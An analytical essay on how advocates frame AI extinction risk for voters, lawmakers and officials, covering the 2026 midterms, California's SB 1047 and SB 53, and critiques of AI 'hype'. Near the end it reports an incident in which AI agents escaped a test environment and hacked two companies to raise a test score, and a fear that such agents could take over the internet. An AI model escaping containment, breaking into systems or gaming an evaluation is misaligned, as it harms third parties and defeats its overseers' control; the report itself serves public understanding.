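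In November 2024, soon after Donald Trump won the presidential election, AE Studio set out a broader appeal to the right in a LessWrong post, *Making a conservative case for alignment*. AE Studio is a Californian software company that also does alignment research, and its staff had been pitching the subject to Republican lawmakers for months. The post suggested presenting alignment as a way to preserve inherited values and to help American companies compete, since an AI that does what its users intend is a better product. This argument gives conservatives a reason to fund alignment research, but much less reason to support limits that would cost companies money. The post was also based on AE Studio's impressions of what Republicans respond to, without a controlled comparison.

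Advocates have approached religious groups in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute runs a programme that helps traditional religions voice their own hopes and fears about AI. In May 2025, two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump as people of faith. They supported AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. A congregation may trust a warning about losing control of AI more when it comes from its own clergy than from a technology institute, though that would be an effect of the messenger as much as of the framing.

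When talking to workers, advocates usually start with the workers' own trade. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that aims to "defend humanity", runs an online tracker of layoffs attributed to AI, according to techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026).

### What campaigns said in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tried many of these frames, but the most prominent was the cost of living. Candidates blamed rising electricity bills on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. According to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centres between January and August, split almost evenly between the parties. Michael Franz, who helps run a project that tracks political advertising, told NPR that Democrats could add environmental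 concerns, while Republicans could present themselves as standing up to big corporations.

Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress and governor. Democrats used them far more often than Republicans. Most linked the companies to high costs or to corruption in Washington, some promised to protect children, and a few warned of AI's dangers. The group, which campaigns against big technology companies, searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", so its count can't show how often candidates mentioned loss of control. It estimated that these ads cost about $60 million, roughly 0.5% of the $11 billion all sides spent on political advertising.

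The prominence of electricity bills supports the general advice to start with everyday concerns, but it also shows how hard it is to predict which concern will catch on. Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended jobs and children, and hadn't tested electricity as a theme.

Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In exit polling reported by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Voters can call several issues a major factor, so this doesn't show that AI outranked other issues.

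It is much harder to tell whether the ads changed any votes. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Two groups linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Andrews had also campaigned for phone-free schools, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, described national conditions that strongly favored Democrats and helped them win in other unlikely places too.

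The funding networks' win rates are even less informative. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom ten won, but Leading the Future had put much of its money into safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

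Political ads may also do less than campaigns hope. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Among the study's roughly 63,000 participants, removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge or attitudes, though the experiment was too small to rule out slight effects on voting.

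Two results bear more directly on how to frame AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message had not resonated where it needed to. Extinction did come up after the vote. Jon Ossoff, who won decisively in Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology titans were building bunkers while warning that their own AI risked human extinction. He combined the risk of extinction with resentment of the very rich, which suggests that a speaker needn't always choose between a near concern and a distant one.

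### From electricity bills to the most capable systems

The case for tailoring is weakest where public anger about an immediate harm has to lead to rules for the most capable AI systems. Trippenbach and colleagues admit this may not happen. Campaigns could end with age limits on chatbots or other symbolic measures that calm people without giving regulators the capacity to handle worse harms.

Data centres show how this could happen. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. But a Republican operative told NPR that the most popular position the party had found was to allow data centres as long as they pay for their own energy. A company could do that and still train whatever it liked. With jobs, it is hard to get people to demand a law at all. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about work but often thought it was up to them to retrain.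 Chatbot laws come closer because they may require testing, but a test of how a product talks to teenagers won't reveal whether an unreleased model would resist being shut down.

Some evidence suggests that voters will go further. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans for a 2025 vote to block state AI regulation for ten years. Curi's *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (2026) reported polls in which voters in those districts cared more about this issue than about data-centre controversies. The group commissioned the polls itself, but if they are right, ordinary voters can care about who has the power to regulate AI.

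Some winners also promised more than cheaper electricity. Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, had campaigned against data centres that push up bills, and came out in favour of state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on ads supporting him. Representative Valerie Foushee, whom Public First supported, promised to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Her promises could lead to strict rules for the most capable systems or to very mild ones.

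Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they call mobilisation around everyday harms necessary. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and posted that his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Democrats loudly demanded new regulation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Anthropic disclosed the same week that it had stopped attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, so it is hard to tell which news mattered more. But politicians responded within days, and neither piece of news was about jobs or children.

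### Whether tailoring misleads people

Soares objected to substitute worries partly because listeners sense that the speaker is hiding something. Tailoring the message to many audiences adds to the problem, because those audiences can compare what they heard. Trippenbach and colleagues also published their strategy, so a union official can read that they chose to talk about jobs partly because concern about jobs might lead to rules on something else.

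The midterm ads took this much further. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future's money had paid for one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First's parent organisation also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. None of these ads mentioned AI, so viewers couldn't learn from them what the sponsors wanted. ControlAI, by contrast, gives politicians of every party the same message.

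Advocates who tailor their message reply that the nearer harms are real and worth stopping. Seismic found that 69 per cent of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and a campaigner can want to prevent such relationships as well as extinction. This is a good answer only if the campaigner would support the measure even if it did nothing about superintelligence, and would still care about children's safety after a law on the most capable systems had passed. It does not excuse a campaign that lets people believe a rare harm is common. Mowshowitz suggests that speakers add that they also have a larger fear, which removes much of the suspicion.

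### One request to three listeners

Suppose an advocate wants a law that requires independent auditors to test the most capable AI systems before a company uses or releases them. The law would protect employees who report dangers, and let a regulator block any system that fails.

The advocate might tell a parent, "I don't think your daughter should be confiding in a chatbot that nobody outside the company has checked." The advocate should say this only if the audits would cover children's safety. If the bill covers only loss of control, the parent would be supporting something other than what was described to them. The parent can write to their representative, and may want to know what to do at home in the meantime.

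A union official may care more about who gets a say. The advocate could begin, "Your members find out what these systems can do after management has bought them. I want the tests done first, and I want the engineers who speak up to keep their jobs." This framing fits its listener least well of the three because the law wouldn't prevent layoffs, and the advocate has to admit that before asking for the union's endorsement.

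An advocate speaking to a defence official could start with procurement: "You wouldn't accept a weapon that its manufacturer couldn't reliably control, and AI companies can't yet promise reliable control of their most capable systems." The official will probably ask about China and want to know exactly what auditors would test. The advocate should bring a short brief with the technical details in an appendix, and could ask which of the department's testing methods would carry over to AI.

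The bill and the advocate's estimate of the danger are the same in all three conversations. At some point, the advocate also tells each listener the same thing: "I'm most worried that a company will build something far more capable than people and lose control of it, and that could kill everyone. This law wouldn't be enough to prevent that, but it would give someone outside the company a chance to stop a dangerous system."

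## The case for modest requests and specialist audiences

Some people who take the danger seriously think that public campaigns, whether blunt or tailored, could make good policy harder to get. They want advocates to concentrate on officials, advisers and technical experts. Many also support incremental measures such as safety reports, testing and whistleblower protection. The two preferences fit together, since an official can see the use of a reporting rule that wouldn't bring people out to protest. But an advocate can choose one without the other, for example by telling a minister's adviser in private that AI may kill everyone, or by running a street campaign for a small measure.

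### Why advocates might avoid a mass movement

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a post on LessWrong, argues for keeping the issue technocratic. If voters split into camps for and against AI safety, advocates will find it hard to work with whichever party ends up opposed. Most people care about harms only once they feel them, which may be too late with superintelligence. Lobbying officials is also quicker than changing public opinion. The post notes that officials deal with asteroid impacts and biological weapons without popular demand, and that voters seemed to have little to do with the 2023 executive order on AI or chip export controls.

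These examples are weaker than they look. No industry profits from asteroid impacts, while AI companies can pay lobbyists to resist regulation. The next president revoked the executive order, and few voters noticed. The author also concedes that climate activism has arguably worked and that AI had become a political issue without much help from advocates.

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published by the policy writer Anton Leicht in September 2025, makes a more detailed case. Leicht thinks people join a movement for specific demands and treat any change in those demands as betrayal, but useful AI policy has to change whenever the technology does. He says that if campaigners had rallied people around a pause at GPT-4's level, their demand would already be unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths,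 but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht therefore expects an AI safety movement to drift towards whatever other grievances brought people in, such as dislike of big companies.

Leicht also fears that organisers would spoil the public support that already exists. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. He credits opposition voiced by Republicans such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, which senators took to be genuine grassroots feeling. If safety groups had organised it, the ban's supporters could have called it manufactured. Experts might also suffer, because opponents would blame them for what protesters did. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates as long as people can tell them apart, but Leicht doubts that people could if the same donors funded both.

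The data-centre ads of the 2026 midterms partly support this. Their focus on electricity bills is the kind of drift Leicht predicted, but both parties ran them, so AI had not yet become the partisan issue that the LessWrong author feared. Leicht's Senate example also shows that public opinion can win an important vote, though he would reply that public opinion won because nobody had organised it.

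Leicht recommends narrow groups that can credibly speak for one constituency, rather than a movement. He admires Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* draws a different lesson from similar worries. It discusses an attack that some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated and people in AI safety condemned. The article suggests that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of warning people before building a broad coalition that could turn their anger into politics. On that view, leaving the public alone is also risky, because some people have already heard the warning.

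### The case for asking for less

After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill, suggested breaking it into smaller pieces and asking separately about audits of the most capable models, protection for whistleblowers and transparency. He bet that if the AI safety community put real effort into any one of these, "something sensible would emerge". He hoped the community would not join forces with unions and anti-disinformation campaigners to pass something much broader. Scott Alexander quotes him in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*.

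A legislator can vote for any of Ball's proposals without believing that AI could kill everyone. Each would also give the government information it lacks about what companies are building, so officials could write better rules later. A commenter on *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* granted that the bill would not fix everything, but thought "surely we are better off in a world where clear whistleblower mechanisms exist".

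Ball is also cautious because he worries that early laws could lock in a mistaken idea of the problem. This worry is much more persuasive to people who think catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at about 50% will usually prefer a clumsy law to a long wait.

The approach depends on small laws leading to bigger ones. *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, written while the bill was new, identifies this as the main uncertainty. Its author expected the bill to help only a little by itself, so most of the bill's value depended on how passing one law affects later ones.

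### What SB 1047 would have done

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, along with modified versions on which another developer had spent $10 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also protected whistleblowers.

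Legislators weakened the bill in August 2024. They replaced a planned regulatory division with a smaller board, removed the threat of perjury charges over false safety statements, and largely prevented the attorney general from suing before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had hesitated over an earlier version, then judged the bill good on balance, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

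Supporters of SB 1047 had described it in the language of ordinary public safety. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the bill's two other sponsors, says the bill would have protected society from AI used for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime. The sponsors called it "common sense", and none of their statements mentions extinction or loss of control. They listed unions, Hollywood artists, the National Organization for Women and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies among its backers, and claimed the support of 77 per cent of California voters. A poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on found a smaller majority, 62 per cent to 25.

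Opponents called the bill fanciful despite the mild language. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, celebrated the veto and asked for regulation based on "science, not science-fiction".

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and said California might well have to act alone. But he thought a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. Wiener replied that the governor was saying the bill both went too far and didn't go far enough.

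### Two readings of the veto

One of the people who helped draft SB 1047 concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares, a friend of this drafter, had given the opposite advice during the drafting. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that the bill was too timid for anyone to believe. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz warning that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance saying that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares infers that politicians saw an attempt to regulate a normal young industry, and had no idea that the bill's drafters were worried about extinction.

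The veto fits both readings because California tried only one version of the bill. The drafter can argue that companies and investors fought even these mild requirements, so they would have fought stronger ones harder. Soares can reply that weakening the bill and leaving out extinction didn't prevent the veto. He admits that the evidence doesn't favour either of them.

They may also disagree less than it seems about what would have passed. Under his post, Soares recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to become law, though he allowed that he might be misremembering in his own favor. He thought his version would have had a better effect on the debate and would have mattered much more if it had passed. His friend was trying to get a law passed, and by that standard Soares's version looks worse even on his own account. When a commenter asked who would have switched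 from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, Soares didn't name anyone. He said he had wanted a different bill, written openly around the threat of extinction, not the same bill with more restrictions.

Other parts of his case are weak. The quotations from Cruz and Vance don't mention SB 1047, and both men had reasons to resist regulation regardless of what California did. He also describes the bill as more or less a demand for annual safety reports, which leaves out its shutdown requirement and liability provisions. Those measures are still small compared with the threat of extinction, but the gap between that threat and what the bill required was narrower than he suggests.

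Framing may have had little to do with the veto. Alexander, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, blames Newsom's wealthy allies, especially Ron Conway, an investor who had helped the governor survive a recall vote and lobbied against SB 1047. These sources had just lost and were angry. But the legislature had passed the bill comfortably, so the outcome depended on Newsom alone, and his decision is poor evidence of how politicians in general respond to a message.

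### The laws that followed

California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier-AI laws since then. Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for harm caused by a model. Wiener presented it as a transparency measure that would leave room for innovation. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

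The weaker bill passed with the same author and governor as the vetoed one, which is the best available evidence for the incremental approach. The weaker bill also resembles what Ball had proposed, without the audits. But in that year AI had also become more capable, and a group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto had published a report recommending transparency, so he could say he now had the evidence he had asked for. Soares would add that it is easier to get a bill signed when it requires very little.

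New York took a similar route. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have stopped companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The sponsors had argued that the bill would hold companies to safety promises they had already made. This is a shrewd way to frame a modest request, because a company that objects has to explain why it doesn't want to keep those promises.

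The law still covers some loss-of-control risks despite the modest language. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to mass casualties or enormous damage. Legislators voted for that wording without anyone having to tell the public that AI could end humanity, though it is unclear whether many of them noticed it.

### Whether the field needs more advocates

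People who favour public advocacy think incremental measures are much too weak for the danger. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* compares even the most ingenious policy that could pass today to a spiderweb in the path of a Boeing 747. Its author wants campaigners to make a pause politically plausible first. The writer Erik Hoel, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, argued in 2023 that nobody in 1970 needed a complete plan for climate change before becoming an activist. Hoel's point only partly answers Leicht's complaint about shifting demands, since climate campaigners could at least ask for lower emissions throughout.

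Another reply, from *An Activist View of AI Governance*, is that there are about three AI governance researchers for every advocate and that this ratio is backwards. The writer, who uses the pseudonym Mass_Driver and was then director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, used public websites and LinkedIn to count the equivalent of roughly 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates in the United States.

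He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters, but a sixth surveyor adds almost nothing when there is only one carpenter. In the same way, research on AI policy does good mainly by helping the people who take it to legislators. He thinks the basic research is largely done and the remaining task is to change the incentives that lead companies to take risks, which requires political pressure.

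The count is rough because many people with research titles also brief officials. Mass_Driver estimated that the ratio would still be almost three to one after allowing for this. He had a financial interest in the answer, as his organisation was short of money and one of the posts was partly a fundraiser. The comparison also assumes that the plans are ready to use. A commenter on *Protesting Now for AI Regulation might be more Impactful than AI Governance* doubted this and thought that working out technical solutions for governance was still a big part of the job.

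California's experience supports both sides. SB 1047 was a finished bill with a legislative majority, and its supporters lost to better-connected opponents, as Mass_Driver would expect. But Newsom signed its successor after a panel of experts wrote a report.

Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, shares Mass_Driver's conclusion but is less interested in the exact ratio. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she says that parliamentarians are too stretched to find and interpret technical papers. She also says that advocates do more than repeat researchers' findings, because lawmakers' objections have raised policy questions that took her team months to think through.

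The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, made a similar argument in mid-2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, while warning readers that this is how he earns his living. He wants at least as many advocates as researchers. He cites a count of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

He partly agrees with Leicht about the audience. He wants advocates to reach the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence over AI policy, along with their advisers, and estimates that most of the top group have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. But he thinks advocates should usually tell these people what they really fear, because officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

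He gives an example from his own work. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risks, not even cyberattacks, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks. He calls the others' choice defensible and still thinks it sometimes makes sense to hold back in a first meeting.

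He also takes seriously the objection that officials stop inviting people they regard as campaigners, since CeSIA is invited to some meetings because it looks like a technical body. He answers that different organisations should take different roles. That seems right, but it works only if officials can tell the organisations apart, and Leicht expects officials to treat them as one movement.

### What would separate the views

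The new state laws are a test of the incremental approach. If legislators in Sacramento or Albany use companies' incident reports to justify binding limits on dangerous models, then small laws do lead to larger ones. If companies persuade them that the existing law already deals with the problem, Soares was right to worry about asking for so little. Either result would take several years to see, and people who expect superintelligence sooner may not want to wait.

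Researchers could test the dispute over SB 1047 faster. They could show legislative staff the same bill with an introduction about either misuse or extinction, then ask the staff whether they would recommend it and what they think it is for. If Soares is right, staff who see the misuse introduction will take the bill for ordinary industry regulation, while his friend would expect the extinction introduction to lose the bill votes. A third group would need to see a much stronger bill with the extinction introduction, since that is closer to what Soares proposed.

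Leicht's fears about a mass movement would gain strong support if polls showed Democrats and Republicans moving apart on AI mainly in places where safety groups had campaigned hard. They would also gain support if legislators' staff gave less weight to constituents' letters after learning that a funded group had prompted them.

It would help to ask officials who have declined to act what stopped them. If most had never heard the argument, the field needs more advocates, but if they had heard it but couldn't find a rule they trusted, it needs more people working out what the rules should be.

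## The objection that talk of extinction is hype, distraction or manipulation

Some listeners never consider an advocate's proposal because they distrust the warning behind it. Critics say that talk of extinction draws concern away from people AI already harms, that it advertises AI companies' products, that campaigners choose words to frighten people, or that it makes the danger worse. These charges rest on different evidence, and an answer to one rarely answers another.

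### Distraction from present harms

The 2023 pause letter cited research by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four replied that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. One of the co-authors, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

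Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at DAIR, made the case at greater length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They described discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They accused corporate laboratories of steering regulators towards "imaginary scenarios", citing as an example the voluntary promises that AI executives made to President Biden in 2023, which they called toothless. The editors of Nature made a similar argument. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to them, quotes their advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

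Hanna and Bender also think that language models understand nothing and can't reason, and they compare them to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys. Anyone who believes this will think time spent on superintelligence is wasted, even if it takes nothing from other causes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk also differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and much less over values. For example, Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests may not be typical. Still, an advocate who hears the word "distraction" should find out early whether the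 listener thinks the danger is real, because if they don't, evidence about whether the topic takes attention from other causes won't help much.

Researchers can test the claim about attention separately, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing,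 how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the chance of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi corrected the p-values for the many hypotheses they tested.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
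|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction was that people in the second experiment thought immediate harms would have somewhat less impact. That result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

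So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least straight away. But participants could rate every problem highly, while editors have limited front-page space and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. Hoes qualified her claim in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, says the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is more than the experiments can establish.

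Government actions in late 2023 also don't settle whether talk of extinction drew attention away from other AI problems. Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. At the British summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks concerned subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle other risks. Settling the question would require comparing hearings, staff time and news coverage over several years, and allowing for ChatGPT, which was drawing attention to every kind of AI problem at the same time.

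### Hype and self-interest

Bender and Hanna also regard the warnings as a kind of advertising. In their book *The AI Con*, they argue that stories of doom credit AI with extraordinary powers and cast its makers as the heroes who will save everyone. The science writer John Horgan, who discusses the book in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, compares AI executives to mobsters running a protection racket.

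Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) applies this argument to system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe how they trained a model and where it failed. Companies publish them voluntarily, and the article suggests that frightening ones are excellent publicity. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but omitted the prompts and interventions that people contributed. Many advocates use such stories, so they should take this complaint seriously. Before telling one, they should find out what instructions the researchers gave the model, and include them.

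David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a different accusation in October 2025: that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *Regulatory capture* ordinarily means that an industry has bent its regulator to its own interests, but critics of AI companies use it for a big company that encourages rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei also rebutted the claims, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025,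 *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

California's bills don't fit this accusation well. SB 1047 and SB 53 were both aimed mainly at the largest developers, so most start-ups would have had nothing to comply with. OpenAI and Google also opposed SB 1047, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Their behaviour fits the charge of hype better, since a company can gain from sounding powerful while fighting any rule that would bind it.

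Advocates usually reply that people with nothing to sell give the same warning. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an earlier account of her work for ControlAI, García Martínez calls the suspicion "a fair concern" when parliamentarians raise it. She tells them that Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out, that Yoshua Bengio shares his worry, and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to speak publicly. In 2024, current and former staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation, saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). People helping with a publicity campaign wouldn't need that protection. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the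 University of Montreal, told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate* that what the companies are doing "could kill us all". He wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium, which would badly hurt their business.

Earlier in the same meeting, García Martínez makes this reply harder for herself by handing the parliamentarian the list of people who signed the 2023 statement and pointing out Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. She presents the executives as authorities and then, if someone questions their motives, says the case doesn't depend on them. An advocate who expects the objection could begin with Hinton and Bengio, and mention the executives later to show that the companies have acknowledged the danger.

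Citing independent scientists addresses only the question about motives. A scientist with no shares in an AI company can still be wrong, and Hanna and Bender complain that industry also funds too much academic research. The advocate eventually has to explain why the danger is real.

### Messages from inside the companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

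A week later, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan noted that senior executives had signed and that the tools were for slowing down if that ever became necessary (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

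In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons why AI companies should slow down. AI had begun to help build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had made him think about what more capable agents might do if they misbehaved in the same way. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

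- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

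These messages make the crudest version of the hype charge harder to believe. A company that only wanted to impress customers would have little reason to let outsiders watch how it trains its models and report what goes wrong. Advocates can now cite many people who do the work, not just their bosses. The companies also don't seem to be acting as a cartel, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against an industry-wide slowdown.

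Sacks also changed his complaint. In 2025 he had treated Anthropic's warnings as a tactic, but after Amodei's essay he considered what would follow if Amodei meant them. He said it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while believing that frontier AI would end humanity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He said Amodei should explain how Anthropic would make AI safe or let someone else lead it. People who want a worldwide halt could challenge Amodei in the same way, though Sacks himself thought the public fear was becoming a panic.

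A more careful version of the self-interest charge still stands. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A company that is ahead may lose very little if everyone slows down together, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute is more critical, and treats such announcements as a way to "manufacture public trust".

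Politicians also had doubts. J.D. Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none of the companies backing Amodei's proposal had yet named a model it would delay as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that month. Before then, however, Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI had held back its largest planned run of one kind of training.

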